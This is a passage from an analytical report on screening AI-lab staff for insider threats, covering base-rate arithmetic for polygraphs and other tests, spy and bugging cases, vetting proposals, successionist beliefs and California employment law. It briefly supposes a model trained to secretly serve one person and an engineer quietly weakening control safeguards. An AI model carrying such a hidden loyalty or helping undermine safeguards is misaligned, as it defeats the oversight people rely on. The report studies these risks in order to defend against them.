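Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test flags 5 percent of ordinary staff and 5 percent of ideologues, meaning people who would misuse their access for a cause. It would miss 19 of every 20 ideologues, and the people it flagged would be no more likely to be ideologues than staff picked at random. Lowering the threshold so that the test flags half the staff would catch half the ideologues, the same as a coin toss would. The test would do no better than chance even if ideologues were common, because it measures something unrelated to the threat.

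Such a test might have found Bruce Ivins, but Montes was very different. Her supervisors thought she was outstanding, and she won one of the highest awards in US intelligence. After her arrest, when they already knew what she had done, officials described her as immature, hostile to authority and convinced of her intellectual superiority. A lab that excluded everyone who was aloof and thought themselves cleverer than their colleagues would lose many of its researchers.

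Hasan's case illustrates a similar point about expert observation. He was a psychiatrist in medical training, and his colleagues presumably knew how to recognize mental illness. They were alarmed by what he said about violence and religion, which they could notice without a clinical test.

Borum's comparison is limited because it depends on studies of imprisoned terrorists, who may differ from those who were never caught. Mental illness could also be more common among insiders who act alone, because no group selects them, whereas terrorist groups have reason to turn away unstable recruits. A psychological interview might have some value if it led a candidate to reveal hostile intentions. A test for mental disorder is still not a good test for ideology, but some ideological insiders may have a disorder.

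### The people who leave no case

These four cases cannot show how often screening fails, because investigators and journalists write about people who passed screening and later acted, not about dangerous applicants whom it rejected or deterred.

Montes was nearly a screening success that nobody could have counted. In 1985 she applied to the Naval Investigative Service as well as DIA. The Naval Investigative Service rejected her, for reasons that are not in the public record and may have had nothing to do with security. If DIA had rejected her too, she might have stayed in her old job, where she had much less useful information to give Cuba, and her case would never have become famous.

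The known cases leave out both the people whom screening stopped and the people whom nobody has caught, and there is no good estimate of either number. Herbig thought it safe to assume that some American spies remained undiscovered, and they are presumably more careful on average than those who were caught. Wilkinson might have stayed unknown if he had kept quiet.

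## Why tests for rare threats flag mostly harmless people

Ana Montes and Bruce Ivins both passed polygraph tests. Two cases are too few to show how often such tests fail, but we can calculate what to expect from a test of any given accuracy. When real threats are rare, even a fairly good test flags far more harmless people than threats.

### Calculating the chance that a flagged person is a threat

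The calculation uses the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless people whom the test flags. Call these b, s and f, and suppose that N people take the test. Of these, N × b are threats, and the test flags N × b × s of them. The other N × (1 − b) people are harmless, and the test flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the threats flagged by everyone flagged gives the chance that a flagged person is a threat, and N cancels out:

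chance = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (s / f)

If a test flags 80 percent of threats and 16 percent of harmless people, s / f is 5, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by five. Even odds become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200.

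The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who are harmless. In the last example, the false-positive rate is 16 percent, but 99.5 percent of the people flagged are harmless.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known worked example comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the Energy Department requested after it began testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The example has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

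Someone still has to decide how deceptive a person must look to fail the test. The committee called a strict threshold "suspicious" and a lenient one "friendly". The last two rows of the table follow from the committee's figures.

| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
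| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for about 99.9 percent.

Passing the friendly test also barely changes the odds that an employee is a spy, which go from 1 in 1,000 before the test to 1 in 1,245 after it. Yet the National Research Council found that federal security officials widely believed that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. Their agencies seemed to be using friendly thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, only 290 people, or 3 percent, gave significant responses or revealed something of substance. The council judged that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable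 damage, even if he had taken three such tests over 15 years.

The same test can work much better for police because they usually test suspects. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The committee concluded that the base rate matters far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. In the spy example, an examiner who caught eight spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. For a failed test to be right half the time, the examiner could flag only eight loyal employees.

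Leak investigations fall somewhere in between. In 2026 the Pentagon tested senior officers, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Loving (2026) reported in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff were tested. Suppose that one of the 50 was a leaker and that the test had the suspicious threshold from the example. About eight innocent people would fail. A failed test would be a useful lead, but the person who failed would have only a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. O'Neill (2026), a 27-year veteran of the CIA, warned in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* against the certainty that such tests can seem to convey.

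### One test and two tests at an invented lab

Suppose an AI lab employs 5,000 people, three of whom would misuse their access. The lab gives everyone a test with 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false-positive rate. On average, the test flags 2.4 of the three threats and about 800 harmless people, so only 0.3 percent of the people it flags are threats.

The lab could give a second test to the people who fail the first, and act only against those who fail both. Doctors often follow a cheap test such as a mammogram with a more accurate one such as a biopsy. Suppose the second test has the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of only 5 percent. If the two tests are independent, the second catches 80 percent of the 2.4 threats flagged by the first, or 1.9, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 800 harmless people, or 40. About 4.6 percent of the people who fail both tests are threats.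 However, the lab now misses 1.1 threats on average instead of 0.6.

Two tests are independent if a harmless person who fails one is no more likely than other harmless people to fail the other, and likewise for threats. Real tests seldom meet this condition. An anxious engineer may fail a polygraph because he is nervous, then seem evasive in an interview for the same reason. If harmless people who failed the first test have a 15 percent chance of failing the second, the lab wrongly flags 120 people instead of 40.

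In the extreme case, everyone who would fail the second test has already failed the first. The lab then catches 2.4 threats and wrongly flags 250 people, the same result as giving everyone only the second test.

| Who gets flagged | Threats caught, of 3 | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails the first test | 2.4 | 800 | 0.3% |
| Anyone who fails both, if the tests are independent | 1.9 | 40 | 4.6% |
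| Anyone who fails both, if harmless people's errors partly overlap | 1.9 | 120 | 1.6% |
| Anyone who fails both, if the results overlap completely | 2.4 | 250 | 1.0% |
| Anyone who fails either, if the tests are independent | 2.9 | 1,009 | 0.3% |

The last row shows the opposite policy, which flags anyone who fails either test. It catches nearly every threat but flags a fifth of the staff. Its catch rate also depends on the tests being independent, and they may not be, because a person who has learned to hide a belief from one examiner may hide it from the next.

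The National Research Council gives the same multiplication rules and warns that any dependence between tests reduces the gain. It found no serious study of how well such combinations work in security screening. It also knew of no second-stage test more accurate than the polygraph, so the invented figure of 5 percent is generous. The second stage is usually an investigation. Police background checks often take 40 hours or more per person. At 40 hours each, following up 800 flags would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years for one investigator.

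### What researchers have tested

The National Research Council based its estimate of the polygraph's accuracy on 57 studies. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which volunteers lied about something they had just done. Examiners could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection when the people tested had no training in beating the test. Only four studies simulated screening, by adding general questions like those security examiners ask.

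Screening is probably harder because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding. A loyal employee who is asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person may remember an indiscreet remark to her husband and react more strongly than a spy would. Screening applicants also involves guessing at future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as drug use, and the committee found no plausible theory linking the two.

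Polygraphs produce confessions, and security officials in several agencies told a National Research Council committee that the tests revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. But people may confess simply because they believe the machine works. The committee knew of no evidence that a real polygraph elicits more admissions than an inert box that people think is a polygraph.

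In October 2006, the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and stopped giving them to employees without a specific cause, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007). Supporters now say the most common polygraph technique is at least 90 percent accurate. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the later research and found that its quality had changed little since 2003 and that the committee's main conclusions still stood.

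Integrity tests have better evidence, but only for predicting ordinary misconduct at work. A large analysis of many studies found an average correlation of 0.33 between test scores and such misconduct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with job performance was 0.21. According to the National Research Council, correcting for measurement flaws raises these figures to 0.47 and 0.34. Such a test could help a shop that loses money to pilfering, but an ideological insider might do well on it, because someone can disapprove of stealing from the till and still think it right to steal a dangerous model.

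Personality inventories look for mental disorders, which most terrorists do not have. The 2009 National Research Council report on select agents added that any such inventory, like polygraphs and integrity tests, would flag mostly harmless people because the behavior it is meant to detect is rare.

Background checks and interviews are more familiar, but researchers have rarely tested them either. The 2003 review found little scientific evidence that background checks identify threats in advance. Checks can turn up discreditable facts. One police program that combined them with polygraphs rejected 1,626 of 2,711 applicants and had to change its standards because most applicants had used illegal drugs at some point.

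Interviewers are also worse at spotting liars than they think. Most people, including experienced police and security officers, do little better than chance when they judge by a speaker's manner, and their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. A group of Secret Service agents did better, getting 64 percent right when guessing would get 50 percent.

Newer software is meant to avoid these problems by scoring employees on what they do at their computers, such as which files they open and when they log in. Some systems add personnel records or psychological data. Developers have few real cases to learn from, partly because companies rarely report insider incidents for fear of embarrassment, and many published studies use simulated employees instead. The National Research Council warned in 2003 that a statistical rule built on dozens or hundreds of variables will look more accurate than it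 is unless its developers have data on hundreds or thousands of people. Data on that many spies would be hard to get, since the United States charged only 139 Americans with spying between 1940 and 1994.

Continuous scoring also creates many more chances for error. If software wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000 each day, a lab of 5,000 people will get about five false alarms a day, or 1,250 in a working year.

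No public study appears to have validated automated scores, polygraph screening, integrity tests or personality inventories against sabotage or terrorism by insiders. The tests may still help identify such people, but an employer who uses them is guessing how well they work.

### Could a catastrophe justify the errors?

A defender of screening can accept all this arithmetic and still want to exclude the people a test flags, because a deliberate pandemic would be far worse than a lost job. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is a threat, H the harm that excluding a real threat would prevent, and C the harm that excluding someone causes. On average, exclusion prevents more harm than it causes when p × H is greater than C. The National Research Council describes a general version of this rule, which minimizes the expected harm from all errors by accounting for how common each group is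 and how harmful each mistake would be.

Suppose that excluding one employee costs the invented lab $1 million, including the harm to the employee. After the first test p is 0.3 percent, so exclusion pays if it prevents more than about $330 million of harm per real threat. After two independent tests this threshold falls to about $22 million. A stolen pathogen or AI model could plausibly do more damage than that, so excluding flagged people could be worthwhile even though most of them are harmless. Critics of screening who cite only the share of harmless people leave out the harm that exclusion could prevent.

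Nobody knows H. In a sketch of how a formal analysis might work, the National Research Council called the expected cost of an undetected spy or terrorist the hardest estimate to make. The damage spies do ranges from almost none to enormous, and many of the 139 Americans charged with spying were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell some secrets. If H at the lab could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion, p × H after the first test ranges from $300,000 to $30 million, and the rule gives opposite answers at the two ends. The committee advised against putting much trust in attempts to quantify the choice, because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh, for example, staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

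If H is large enough, the rule also implies that the lab should dismiss every employee, including those who pass the test. An employee who passes the first test still has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being a threat, so if H is $10 billion, p × H is about $1.4 million, which is more than the cost of exclusion. Part of the mistake is treating C as fixed, because the 800th dismissal would harm the lab far more than the first. But when H is that large, the calculation mostly supports ensuring that no single employee can cause the catastrophe, or not building the dangerous thing at all. A two-person rule reduces the danger from all three threats, including those the test would miss.

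H also has to be the harm that exclusion prevents, which may be much less than the harm an attack would do. Someone turned away from one laboratory may find work at another, and most select agents also occur in nature, as NSABB pointed out. The case for strict exclusion is stronger for smallpox, because the virus survives only in two official repositories. It is likewise stronger for an AI model that only one company can build than for one that several rivals can match, which is more like anthrax.

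Finally, errors accumulate when an employer repeats the test. If a harmless person has a 16 percent chance of failing each time, and each result is independent, the chance of failing at least once in three rounds is 41 percent. At the invented lab, about 2,000 harmless people would fail at least once. If the same nervous people fail every time, fewer people come under suspicion, but they remain suspects after every round. Either way, dismissing people after a single failure would do much more harm over a career than the figures for one round suggest.

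The rule works better when C is small. Rejecting an applicant usually costs less than removing someone whose skills took years to develop, so an employer can act on weaker evidence when hiring. A follow-up inquiry costs even less. A $5,000 inquiry after the first test is worthwhile if H is above about $1.7 million and the inquiry would reliably identify a real threat. The second condition is important. In 2003 the National Research Council understood that follow-up investigations at the Energy Department almost always cleared people unless they had confessed. It advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for dismissal.

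### Applicants who stay away and applicants who prepare

A test that never caught anyone might still be worthwhile, because it could discourage dangerous people from applying. The National Research Council thought polygraphs probably had some deterrent effect, but was struck by the lack of scientific evidence about what deters people. A friendly threshold, which almost everyone passes, could be enough to deter people as long as they did not know how few fail.

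Deterrence would also not show up in the test results. Suppose the test deterred half of the threats at the invented lab, leaving 1.5 on average. It would still wrongly flag 800 people, and the share of flagged people who were threats would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 percent. A lab that judged the program by its flags would think it had become worse, even though it had halved the number of threats. A lab can also always claim that a test that catches nobody is deterring people, but it could not show this from its own records.

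Good applicants may stay away too, and there are many more of them. Whether a test deters someone probably depends on whether they believe in it. An able scientist with other job offers may not want to risk a false accusation, while a committed ideologue who has read the research on polygraphs may decide the odds of passing are acceptable.

An ideologue can also prepare for screening. People can consciously alter every bodily signal that the polygraph records, and in some laboratory studies liars who did so escaped detection. The National Research Council could not tell whether these techniques would also fool an examiner who was looking for them. Questionnaires and interviews are easier to prepare for, since the acceptable answer to a question about loyalty or violence is usually obvious. An organized group or a foreign government could also coach its recruits.

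Coaching helps threats pass, but harmless people have no reason to seek it, so just as many of them are flagged. If coaching cut the sensitivity of the lab's first test from 80 to 20 percent, the lab would catch 0.6 threats on average and still flag 800 harmless people. Fewer than one in 1,300 flagged people would be a threat.

### Testing only the people with the most dangerous access

Two official commissions in 2002 wanted to limit polygraph screening to the people who could do the most damage. One of them, led by the former FBI director William Webster, said this would minimize the risk of false positives. The National Research Council supported the policy but pointed out that testing fewer people reduces only the total number of false positives. It does not make a harmless person who takes the test less likely to fail, or a failed test more likely to be right.

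Suppose 100 of the lab's 5,000 employees can copy the weights of its best model. If the lab gives the first test only to them, it will wrongly flag 16 people instead of 800. Each flagged person will still have only a 0.3 percent chance of being a threat if threats are no more common in this group than among other staff. But the lab can investigate 16 people properly, since at 40 hours each that takes 640 hours, or about four months of one investigator's time.

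The figures improve if dangerous people seek out dangerous access. If one of the three threats is in the group of 100, the base rate there is 1 percent, and 4.8 percent of the people flagged will be threats. That is slightly better than the result of giving everyone two independent tests. Members of this group can also do the most harm, so H is higher, and p × H could justify a closer look even if p were no higher than elsewhere.

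C also rises, because the people who can copy or alter a frontier model are often the hardest to replace. That is a reason to spend more on investigating a flag before acting on it. The group with this access is small only if the lab limits access. If 3,000 employees can reach the weights, testing them all would wrongly flag about 480.

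## How frontier AI labs vet staff, and which beliefs would count

AI companies have begun to watch their staff more closely, mainly because they fear spies and thieves. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its employees, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. The company told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Strict vetting could mean anything from a criminal records check to long interviews with former colleagues.

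Anthropic described the threat more specifically in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that competitors and actors backed by foreign states could put pressure on employees after they join. A careful identity check can catch applicants using false identities, but it doesn't help against pressure that starts after hiring.

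OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Parts of its offices are behind turnstiles or inside "tented spaces". Meta's superintelligence lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

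Walls and turnstiles hinder an ideologue as much as a spy, but the people who vet staff have to know what to look for. Former intelligence officers have mostly been trained to look for ties to foreign governments.

### Vetting in proportion to access

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a fuller scheme, prompted by a dispute in June 2026 over whether foreign staff could use Anthropic's newest models. It adapts the technology control plan, a written procedure that defense and semiconductor companies use to decide who may see restricted technology. The amount of vetting depends on how much harm a person's access would let them do. The last column of the table is an estimate of how each level would work against a US citizen with an ideological aim and no foreign ties, a case the scheme was not designed for.

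| Access | Proposed vetting | Chance of detecting a domestic ideologue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists | Almost none |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking knowledge | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries | Almost none |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for the most sensitive roles | Some, if she answers candidly or her behavior changes |

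US arms-export rules use the term "substantive contacts" for regular travel to a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests someone might pass technology on. Nationality alone does not disqualify a person under those rules. Asking about such contacts makes sense if the worry is a foreign government, and an investigator can check most of them.

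For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for deciding on security clearances, and names foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors to weigh. SEAD-4 also has a guideline on allegiance, but it concerns support for acts such as sabotage, espionage, terrorism or sedition against the United States. It does not obviously cover someone who thinks AI should eventually replace all humans.

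A task force has also proposed graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls in its SL5 Standard for AI Security. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a five-level scale that the research organization RAND published in 2024. A lab at that level should be able to withstand the most capable governments even when they make stealing its model weights a top priority. So this standard, too, is designed around state-backed attackers, although many of its controls would constrain anyone.

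The US government has offered to help AI labs vet staff. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about a person's access.

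That would give labs information they cannot get on their own, but it would also make mistakes hard to find. Some of the FBI's select agent rejections turned out on appeal to rest on wrong information. An engineer who never learns the basis for a recommendation cannot correct errors in it, and neither can her employer.

### The recorder in the OpenAI meeting room

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

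According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device in an executive conference room on September 30. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The device's contents were encrypted.

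The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace where it came from. The company then put a camera in the room, which, according to the FBI, recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. Some later reports say this footage, from October 5, shows him planting the device, but by the government's account OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

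The complaint also says that he repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and that he left a bag with his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. Investigators say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that ran continuously and encrypted its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since claimed to have dozens of meeting recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

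The complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings, but officials suggested a motive when the Department of Justice announced his arrest. The Director of National Intelligence spoke of protecting intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the US attorney of people who try to steal American technology. But the only charge is interception, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

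Much of the argument in court has been about Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia, which prosecutors say make him likely to flee. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family, that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that a Saudi military officer rebooked the tickets when the first flight fell through. His lawyer replied that the officer is an in-law of Alfozan's wife and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond, an offer that the judge, Alex Tse, compared to a blank check.

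Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October but agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The defense had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

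It is too early to assign a motive to this case, whether espionage, money, ideology or something else. The case is more useful as evidence about detection. If the allegations are true, Alfozan was caught because somebody noticed a physical device. OpenAI already had the hallway footage, and may also have had his searches for meeting rooms, but these seem to have meant little until there was a device to connect them to. The same was true of the door records in Bruce Ivins's laboratory. Alfozan also allegedly got into a room he had no authority to enter, which a better lock might have prevented regardless of his beliefs. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) quote researchers who similarly called for tighter limits on what staff can reach after the arrest.

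### What a screen for ideology would look for

A lab that screened for ideologues as well as spies would need to say which beliefs it considered a risk. The obvious candidates are hard to separate from opinions that respected people hold in public.

Successionism is the most unusual of them. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) quotes him and treats the view as a danger. The writer Daniel Faggella wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" determine the future of life. Both men might answer yes if a questionnaire asked whether AI should replace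 humanity, but Sutton is forecasting succession and advising people to accept it, while Faggella is setting a standard that a machine would have to meet.

The opposite extreme is a person who would sabotage AI in order to stop it. Labs screening for such people have to distinguish those who want AI development to stop from those who would commit sabotage to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how governments should enforce an international agreement, not encouraging engineers to sabotage their employers.

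The fear behind his argument is also common among industry leaders. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", so a rule that screened out everyone who thought AI might cause human extinction would exclude them too.

Another category is loyalty to a state, a leader or a movement. When Ana Montes was sentenced in 2002 for spying for Cuba, she told the court, "I obeyed my conscience rather than the law." Vetting is best suited to finding people like her, because loyalty to a foreign state often leaves traces such as trips, contacts and payments, but these traces can be ambiguous. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case cite a message in which a Saudi royal told Alfozan that his country needed him more than the United States did. He replied "100", Focal News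 reported, meaning roughly that he agreed. People who work abroad often say such things to important people at home, but a recruit might also say this to a handler.

Loyalty to a leader might be undetectable if the leader runs the company. Banerjee and Aarne's worst case is a model trained to secretly serve someone. An engineer who trained such a model for a chief executive she admired would look to others at the company like an unusually dedicated employee.

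### Michael Druggan and beliefs stated in public

In July 2025, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, reportedly parted ways with an employee, Michael Druggan, after he posted publicly about AI replacing humans. This is the closest thing to a test of how a lab treats successionism.

The order of events makes it plausible that the posts led to his departure, but does not establish that they did, or that anyone at xAI thought he was dangerous. A company might part with someone over posts like these because they embarrass it, because he and his managers disagree about what they are building, or because his managers fear what he might do with his access. Only the last reason is a security judgment. Nothing reported involves copying a file or weakening a safeguard, so the case is weak evidence of a threat and no evidence that removing people for their opinions prevents attacks.

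Someone who planned to steal a model for the sake of AI would have good reason to keep quiet about their beliefs, as Montes learned to do. A person who argues for AI succession under their own name, where their employer can read it, gives up the advantage of surprise. This suggests that open successionists are on average less worrying than hidden ones.

This is only an average, though. Nidal Hasan was open about his views before the Fort Hood shooting, and he alarmed his colleagues partly because he talked about violence by people in his own position. The equivalent at a lab would be an engineer who goes from saying that AI deserves to succeed humanity to asking how anyone would notice if the model weights went missing. A manager can follow up on the question about the weights without having an opinion on whether AI should succeed humanity.

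If a lab also punishes the first remark, others who agree with the remark will probably stop saying so, and the lab will have less information.

### From a belief to an act

The claim that a successionist is a threat contains several steps, and each can fail.

A belief would count only if the person holds it sincerely, since people in AI also argue about the far future for fun and post things to provoke one another. The belief also has to apply to the models they work with. Someone who accepts Faggella's standard may think that current systems fall far short of being worthy successors, in which case releasing one would achieve nothing and might discredit the idea.

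They must then conclude that succession needs their help. A person who shares Sutton's view that the outcome is inevitable has little reason to risk prison to bring it about a few months sooner. They must also believe that theft or sabotage would be useful, though a stolen model could just as easily lead governments to impose the controls that a successionist would most dislike. Finally, they must be willing to deceive their colleagues and commit a serious crime, which most people are not, whatever they believe.

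Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the sincere successionists who reach each of the last four steps gets past it. Then one in 625 would act, though the true figure could be far higher or lower. Several moderately unlikely steps in a row make a rare event, which fits McCauley and Moskalenko's finding that very few people with radical ideas act on them.

The chain is shorter for someone who wants to stop AI. An engineer who believes that her employer is likely to kill everyone within a few years already has a reason to act urgently and a moral argument for breaking rules. She would still have to believe that sabotage would work. Crippling one lab's model may only give the lead to a competitor that she trusts even less, and that risk is much of the case against sabotage from her point of view. It would be a weaker reason to hold back if she came to think that one lab was far ahead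 of the rest.

A recruiter can supply the missing steps for a person loyal to a foreign state by choosing the target, explaining why it matters and promising protection. This is another reason to examine people's contacts instead of their opinions.

A belief can still be a real risk factor, even if it is a bad reason to fire someone. Suppose that 250 of a lab's 5,000 employees are successionists, and that three employees, one of them a successionist, would misuse their access. Successionists would then be more than nine times as likely as other employees to misuse their access. But 249 of the 250 would be harmless, and a lab that dismissed them all would still employ two of the three people who are threats.

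A better argument for caring about what staff believe concerns job performance rather than crime. An engineer whose job is to keep a model under human control might do it half-heartedly if she thinks humans ought to lose control. She could skip an optional test or argue for a looser safeguard without stealing or breaking anything. No monitoring system would flag this, because weighing up tests and safeguards is her job. A lab therefore has good reason to ask applicants for such a post whether they want that work to succeed. But the question is about fitness for one job, and it doesn't justify investigating everyone else's opinions.

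### What a private employer may ask

Labs that did want to screen for belief would meet legal limits, especially in California, where most of them have their headquarters.

Federal law gives private employers broad freedom to consider a person's politics. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers religion but not political opinion. California law is stricter. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to adopt policies that control employees' political activities or affiliations, or to influence their political actions by threatening to dismiss them. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held, in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone*, that political activity includes supporting a cause as well as a candidate, so campaigning for a ban on advanced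 AI would very probably count. The sections don't expressly forbid an interviewer to ask about politics, but a lab that acted on the answer would risk a lawsuit. It could still dismiss someone for copying files, even if they did so for a political cause.

Successionism is harder to classify. It might be a political opinion if it comes with a demand about what the law should allow, or it might be closer to a creed. Federal regulators treat a moral belief as religious if a person holds it with the strength of a traditional religious view, so a sincere successionist could try to argue that the belief qualifies. California courts have been more demanding. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), an appeals court decided that a man's sincere veganism was not a religious creed because it was not a comprehensive system of belief about ultimate questions. Successionism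 is about ultimate questions, but it is unclear whether it is comprehensive enough to meet that standard.

Other laws limit screening methods. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. California employers may read what an applicant posts publicly, but section 980 of the Labor Code generally forbids them to demand access to private social media accounts.

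The law also makes it difficult to run background checks in secret. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life. The employer must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report, as Just Security explains. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act has similar rules on disclosure and consent. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

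He has a point about spies, who could learn from a report what the investigators know. For a check on beliefs, the same rules look more like a safeguard, because the person being checked can see what someone has said about her and dispute it. The California act also makes an exception when an employer already suspects a worker of wrongdoing. Companies can therefore investigate suspected misconduct quietly but must be open about general checks on character, which is close to the distinction that the evidence on belief and action supports.

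Federal involvement could loosen some of these limits and tighten others. California's discrimination law makes an exception for security regulations set by the United States or the state, so a binding federal rule on who may handle model weights could override parts of that law. An offer of help under Memorandum 11 may not count as such a rule. Just Security proposes that Congress exempt a defined set of sensitive AI jobs from the disclosure requirements and keep the other protections.

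But the First Amendment does apply when a federal agency judges beliefs. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of certain communist organizations to work in any defense facility. The Court objected that the law covered members whatever their job and whether or not they shared the organization's unlawful aims, but it accepted that Congress could protect sensitive posts with a narrower rule. A government list of unacceptable views about AI would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, since successionists have no organization to join.

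### Who would screen the people in charge

All these schemes assume that somebody above the employee decides whether to trust her. Founders and chief executives answer only to a board, and some founders control the votes that choose the board. Both can also redirect a model by giving an order.

The people who lead AI companies have their own beliefs about AI. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Larry Page, who then ran Google. Page argued that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and he accused Musk of being a "speciesist" for favoring humans over machines. A screen for dangerous opinions designed by either man might have excluded the other.

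Defense contracting partly solves the problem of who vets a company's leaders. Before a company can hold classified information, the government must clear its most senior manager and the officials who run its security and insider-threat programs. The government vets the senior manager under the same guidelines as everyone else, and the company loses its classified work if that manager can't be cleared. But an AI lab that develops a model with private money doesn't need a clearance to own the weights, so an executive who failed the check could keep control of the model even if the lab lost a government contract.

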